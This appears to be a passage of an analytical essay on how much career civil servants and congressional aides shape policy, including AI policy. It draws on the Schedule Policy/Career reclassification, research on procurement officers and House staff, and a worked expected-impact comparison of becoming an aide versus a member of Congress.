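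This is close to what the career guides claim, and it comes from an administration that wants career staff to have less independence. But OPM had a legal reason to stress their influence. The law allows the president to remove these protections only from jobs of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the administration has read those words more broadly than its predecessors did, to cover even "viewing" or "circulating" a proposed regulation. Someone who circulates a draft may have no say in it, so the figure of 50,000 is a poor estimate of how many career staff shape policy.

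Reclassified employees are still career staff, and agencies must still hire them on merit. OPM director Scott Kupor (2026), in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, told agencies that they may not demand personal or political loyalty or punish whistleblowers. But these employees can no longer appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears such cases for other federal workers, and their own agencies are responsible for enforcing the remaining protections.

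The rule itself reclassified no employees. On June 3, 2026, Trump signed an order that made about 8,000 employees removable at will, far fewer than OPM had estimated. Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, counted more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix. (Several employees can hold the same position.) Kupor said that 97% were at or above GS-15, the highest grade on the government's general pay scale.

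Many of the listed jobs involve managing procurement, personnel or budgets, and Bednar doubts that the people in them make much policy. Michigan Public's *Trump strips job protections from 8,000 federal workers* (2026) also lists some who clearly do, including heads of policy offices and officials who oversee grants. The White House budget office was especially affected, with 137 positions listed in a workforce of 518, including some in grades GS-13 and GS-14. An ordinary policy analyst in another agency has probably kept full protection so far, but the analyst's boss may have lost it.

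Bednar suspects that the administration began with senior jobs because converting them is easier to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. Michigan Public reports that officials haven't ruled out an expansion. By August the State Department was already looking for more jobs to convert (Heckman 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*).

Several unions and advocacy groups have sued, arguing that the president exceeded the powers Congress gave him and that employees can't lose their job protections without due process. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), for example, describes the reclassified jobs as non-political positions whose protections Congress had required. The cases have moved slowly, partly because courts paused them until the government finished the rule or the president named the positions. On October 7, 2026,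 the government asked the court to dismiss one of the cases, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Trump*. Neither that docket nor the one in the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump* showed a ruling on the merits by mid-October.

Later that month the administration lost a related case. Judge Jesse Furman rejected its argument that civil service law unconstitutionally limits the president's power to fire people (Wagner, 2026, *Judge*). Schedule Policy/Career rests mainly on an exception within that law, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the new category is legal.

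Kupor defends the change on grounds of democratic accountability, since voters elect the president, not the staff who carry out the president's policies. Don Moynihan, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public that officials who fear dismissal will keep bad news to themselves. One of his examples is the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, whom the administration fired after the agency cast doubt on Trump's claim to have destroyed Iran's nuclear facilities. That official was an appointee who never had civil service protection, so the firing illustrates what career staff may now fear but is not evidence of how they have behaved since June.

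The change could even increase how much work leaders delegate. In the delegation model, leaders give the most freedom to officials who share their goals. Staff who can be fired at will might write more of the text, but they would have less chance to include anything their leaders dislike.

### Who chose the staff?

If mid-level officials do shape policy, voters can reasonably ask who put them there. Senator Ted Cruz raised this question in a series of letters to federal agencies in 2024, when the Biden administration was borrowing AI specialists under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The act lets agencies bring in staff from universities and think tanks, often while the home institution keeps paying them. Cruz said these specialists might be "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders and not the American people".

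The Washington Examiner made the same criticism of Buchanan. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also invested early in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls on chips.

Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He said that throughout his career he had wanted the US to stay ahead of China in AI, and that Trump has used the same law to hire AI experts. The documents also show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary, so the public paid for his work.

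His reply responds well to the suggestion that donors gave him instructions, for which the Washington Examiner offers no evidence, but it doesn't fully answer Cruz. A foundation can influence policy without instructing anyone if it pays to train people who already share its views and the government then hires from that group. This matters more when staff have more influence, so people who recommend these jobs because of their influence have particular reason to take the objection seriously.

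OPM objects more broadly to any career official who resists an elected president. The legal scholars Anya Bernstein and Cristina Rodríguez offer a reply in *The Accountable Bureaucrat* (2023), which draws on interviews with political appointees and career officials. In their account, the two groups usually work out decisions together. Appointees bring the administration's priorities, and career staff bring knowledge of the subject, the law and the people affected. Bernstein and Rodríguez argue that this makes agencies more accountable than obedience to the president alone would.

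As with Page's interviews, officials were describing their own conduct and may have made it sound more cooperative than it was. They were also describing agencies where career staff could tell an appointee that a plan was illegal or unworkable without risking their jobs, which the 8,000 people on the June list can no longer do.

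## Whether it matters which person holds a staff job

Staff can have a lot of influence as a group even if it makes no difference which of them holds a particular job. Suppose every analyst a government might hire would recommend the same threshold for regulating AI models, and ministers always accept the recommendation. The analysts then decide the threshold, but replacing one with another wouldn't change it. Someone choosing a career needs to know their counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with them in the job and what would happen with whoever would otherwise hold it.

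The British ministries in Page's study moved officials to new subjects about every three years, as if they were largely interchangeable. Economists have tested whether other officials are interchangeable by following them from one employer to another.

### Procurement officers in Russia

In *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (2023), Best, Hjort and Szakonyi studied 16 million public purchases in Russia. Procurement officers there run online auctions for schools, hospitals, ministries and other public bodies. The officer writes the announcement, which sets the specification, the maximum price and the deposit bidders must pay, and then leads the review of applications.

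Many officers buy for several organisations, and many organisations use several officers, so Best and colleagues could compare what one organisation, such as a hospital, paid for the same kind of item under different officers. Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, and about half of that was due to the individual officers. Prices fell sharply when an organisation switched to a more effective officer. Best and colleagues estimate that raising the worst quarter of buyers to the 75th percentile would save about $10 billion a year.

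Individuals therefore explain about a fifth of the variation in price, which is a lot for people working under the same procurement law. But this measures skill at a fixed task, since procurement officers don't decide what the state should buy. The economists chose standard goods, such as printer paper, because the officer's only aim is to pay as little as possible within the rules, so the price shows which of two officers did better. Two people drafting an AI bill may disagree about whether developers should need a licence, and no such measure shows who is right. Russia also has no central service to recruit and train procurement officers, so they may differ in skill more than civil servants elsewhere.

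The same rule can have quite different effects depending on which officials apply it. At certain times, Russia favoured domestic manufacturers by paying winning bidders only 85% of their bid if they supplied foreign goods. The rule cut prices by 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but by only 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Ineffective officials had been attracting few bidders, and the rule encouraged more local firms to compete. The effects of an export rule for AI chips could also depend on who applies it.

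### Aides in the House of Representatives

The economists Kao and Ji (2025) used a similar method in *Puppetmasters or Pawns?* to study the personal staff of House members. Aides' names don't appear on the bills they write, so Kao and Ji looked at how an office's output changed as aides came and went. They had payroll records from 2016 to 2022 for about 15,000 aides, of whom about 2,800 changed offices. Their main measure of output was the number of bills an office helped introduce.

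In Kao and Ji's basic model, an office's output in a quarter is the sum of its aides' contributions, a contribution from the member's office itself, and an adjustment for the date. As a hypothetical example, suppose one office produces 30 bills and another produces 10, with aides contributing 12 of the first office's bills and 4 of the second's. Aides then account for 8 of the 20 bills in the gap, or 40%. When Kao and Ji compared the more productive half of offices with the less productive half, their main estimates of this share ranged from 37% to 49%. The share rose to about 65% when they included aides who never changed offices.

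Kao and Ji's 40% is the share of the gap between offices that differences between aides explain. It is compatible with Ted Kennedy's estimate that staff do 95% of the detailed work on bills. If every office had equally productive aides, they would explain none of the gap, even if they wrote every bill. Kao and Ji's figure is closer to what a job applicant needs to know.

Those differences are large. The average aide adds about 1.4 bills a quarter, compared with about 14 for the member's office, but the median aide adds almost none because most aides don't work on legislation. A handful add as many as a member does. The job also matters. The same person contributes roughly three or four times as much in most legislative jobs as in a typical other job, but less than a third as much when working as chief of staff, because a chief of staff has an office to run.

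A new aide's effect appears in the quarter the aide arrives, and Kao and Ji detected no effect after the aide left. This timing makes it more likely that the aide caused the change. It also means aides can't expect an office to continue their work after they leave, although any law they helped pass will remain. The average aide in the sample stayed in Congress for just over two years.

Most bills die in committee, so introducing more of them may achieve little. Aides explained only 20–25% of the gap in bills that left committee or passed the House. The share was about 40% again for bills that became law, but this estimate is less certain because few bills become law. An aide's measured contribution also includes ideas from lobbyists who follow the aide from office to office.

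Kao and Ji also estimated who determines the political content of bills. Members accounted for 70% of the left-right differences between offices, and nearly all of the differences between offices of the same party. Aides accounted for 78% of the differences on a second scale, which covers disagreements that don't follow party lines. Aides might have similar influence over AI bills that don't split the parties. But political scientists find the second scale hard to interpret. Kao and Ji also assumed that people who contribute to more bills have more say over the content.

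Earlier research found much smaller effects. Montgomery and Nyhan (2017), in *The Effects of Congressional Staff Networks in the U.S. House of Representatives*, tested whether members who had employed the same aide behaved more alike than their party, seniority and other characteristics would predict. They measured legislative effectiveness with a score based on how far a member's bills get, with more weight on important bills. If the members linked to an office by senior staff scored one point higher, that office scored about 0.04 points higher, which is small given the score's standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

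Members who shared senior or policy staff also voted slightly more alike, but party, district and a few personal characteristics already explained about 90% of the variation in voting. For effectiveness, the political scientists couldn't rule out that members were already similar before they shared an aide. Their approach also assumes that aides have a lasting effect on the offices they leave, but Kao and Ji did not find one on the number of bills. In the lower houses of Arizona, Indiana and New Mexico, legislators who shared staff did not consistently vote more alike.

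### Which aides have influence

Sara Hagedorn's dissertation, *Taking the Lead* (2015), is about ideas rather than output. She surveyed 530 current and former congressional staff and studied five offices in detail. Aides were more likely to set the policy agenda if they had a close relationship with their boss, more experience and a larger professional network. These differ from person to person, so her results suggest that it matters who holds the job. But a member may also grow close to an aide because the aide keeps suggesting ideas the member already likes.

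Hagedorn had worked in the Senate for seven years, and in her acknowledgements she describes many of the respondents as friends and colleagues. Friends and former colleagues also ran several of the five offices. These ties probably got her franker answers, but people still in touch with a former Senate colleague may be better connected than the average aide.

Aides can also influence policy when many of them make the same mistake. *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2018) reports a 2016 survey that asked senior aides what their constituents thought about issues such as raising the minimum wage and repealing the Affordable Care Act. The aides systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. A member who relies on an aide's mistaken judgment may unintentionally vote against the district's wishes, and replacing the aide with someone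 who shares the misconception wouldn't help. An applicant who understood the district better could make a difference, but would first have to notice an error that most colleagues share.

### Influence that depends on the boss

80,000 Hours cites two studies of lobbying as evidence that aides gain influence from their relationships with legislators. One of them, *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012), found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. 80,000 Hours infers that aides still in Congress have at least as much influence as these lobbyists.

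The lobbyists knew just as much about policy after the senator left, but they had lost access to someone in power. Lobbyists with ties to the House or Senate lost substantial revenue only if the departing politician had served on one of the main tax or spending committees. This suggests that much of their influence depended on the politician's position. They still kept about three-quarters of their revenue, so clients were paying for more than access to one senator. Revenue also measures what clients think a lobbyist can do, which may be more than the lobbyist can deliver.

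In the second study, Baumgartner and colleagues recorded which side won when interest groups disagreed about a policy. The side with more former officials among its lobbyists won 63% of the time. The side with more high-level allies in government, such as the White House or party leaders in Congress, won 78% of the time, and the side with more mid-level allies won 60% of the time. The last figure is the most relevant to mid-level jobs, but 80,000 Hours gives it only in a footnote.

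A side that wins 60% of the time has an advantage, but the results suggest that a senior ally gives a considerably larger one. The results don't prove this, because senior officials may prefer to support proposals that are likely to win anyway.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) compared economic growth before and after national leaders died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of such deaths rarely depends on the economy. Growth changed after the deaths, most clearly in autocracies, where leaders face fewer constraints. A prime minister who has to persuade a parliament and a cabinet may therefore matter less than the job title suggests.

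Leaders can also get credit for good luck. In *Leadership or Luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) proposed a test that randomly shuffles leaders' terms in office to see how much leaders would appear to matter by chance alone. Luck is just as much a problem when judging an aide on two years of work.

These studies can't show whether leaders matter more than staff, because growth rates and numbers of bills aren't comparable. Kao and Ji come closest, since they measure both effects in bills. In most of their estimates, the member's office explains more of the gap than the aides do, but the office's share includes the effect of any aides who stayed with one member throughout. They also found that productive aides add more when they work for a productive member, which supports the usual advice to choose a boss carefully.

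### The budget per official

The 2019 article by 80,000 Hours gives rough estimates of budget per official, which offer a different way to compare ranks. The text lists the discretionary budget, the part that Congress sets each year, as $1.2 trillion, but the estimates match the $1.7 trillion figure for 2022 in a footnote.

| Group | Approximate number | Budget per person, from $1.7 trillion | Budget per person, from $1.2 trillion |
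|---|---|---|---|
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior executives and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between ranks, because the average senior official oversees about 31 times as much as the average Washington employee whichever budget is used. But each row divides up the entire budget, so the same dollar counts for an analyst, for the analyst's director and for the appointee above them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this double-counting and calls the figures more of an upper bound. It guesses that they greatly overstate junior people's influence and understate senior people's.

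The article also estimates that a Washington employee will spend an average of 6% of their career in the Senior Executive Service. The senior years would then contribute $8.5 million to the average annual budget over a career (6% of $142 million), and the other years $4.3 million (94% of $4.6 million). About two-thirds of the total would come from senior years that most employees never reach. The true share would be higher if 80,000 Hours is right about which way the figures are biased.

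The 6% looks too high. Even if all of the roughly 7,000 senior executives worked in Washington, they would make up only about 2% of the 370,000 employees there. At 2%, the senior years contribute $2.8 million and the others $4.5 million, so the senior share falls to just under two-fifths. In the same article, 80,000 Hours supposes that a typical entrant to AI policy has a 10% chance of reaching a senior role. Those who reach one would have to spend 60% of their careers at that level to produce an average of 6%, but only 20% to produce an average of 2%.

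The calculation also doesn't measure how much the particular official matters. An official may oversee $142 million that Congress has already assigned to particular programmes, and a successor might spend it the same way.

### Power in the job and the chance of getting it

The table below shows how working as a committee aide could be a better choice than running for Congress because the aide's job is easier to get. The numbers are invented, except for the chance of becoming a member of Congress, which is 80,000 Hours' figure of 1 in 330 for former staffers.

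| | Member of Congress | Committee aide |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year's proposals if all of them became policy | 1,000 | 50 |
| Chance that a proposal survives | 30% | 20% |
| Share of the value that a replacement wouldn't have achieved | 50% | 20% |
| **Counterfactual impact in the job** | **150** | **2** |
| Chance of getting the job | 0.3% | 30% |
| **Expected impact for someone who tries** | **0.45** | **0.6** |

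The best argument for the career advice is that someone choosing between the two careers would expect to achieve slightly more by trying to become an aide, even though the member makes 75 times as much difference as the aide.

The result is sensitive to its assumptions, however. If a replacement aide would have achieved 90% of the value instead of 80%, the aide's expected impact falls to 0.3, which is less than the member's. The odds of winning a seat also vary by candidate. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours puts them at perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers and between 1 in 8 and 1 in 12 for Harvard and Yale law graduates who try. At 1 in 40, the member's expected impact is 3.75, about six times the aide's original figure. The table also covers only one year in each job, and members often serve much longer than aides, though an aide can still run for Congress later.

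How a staffer compares with whoever would otherwise have the job is probably the hardest part to estimate. 80,000 Hours thinks that government jobs attract less competition than similarly influential jobs in industry, because many people prefer the pay and freedom of the private sector. If so, government jobs are easier to get, and the next candidate is likely to be weaker. But this is only its impression, and it probably doesn't apply to the most sought-after posts.

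The next candidate for a job on AI in Congress may not know much about the subject. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides come to him because their boss wants to "do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. That leaves an aide plenty of discretion, and one who understands AI could use it very differently from one who relies on company briefings. Hammond's organisation runs a fellowship to train such aides, so he has a reason to emphasise the shortage. Programmes like his will also reduce the shortage, and an AI specialist who applies in a few years may be competing with several other specialists.
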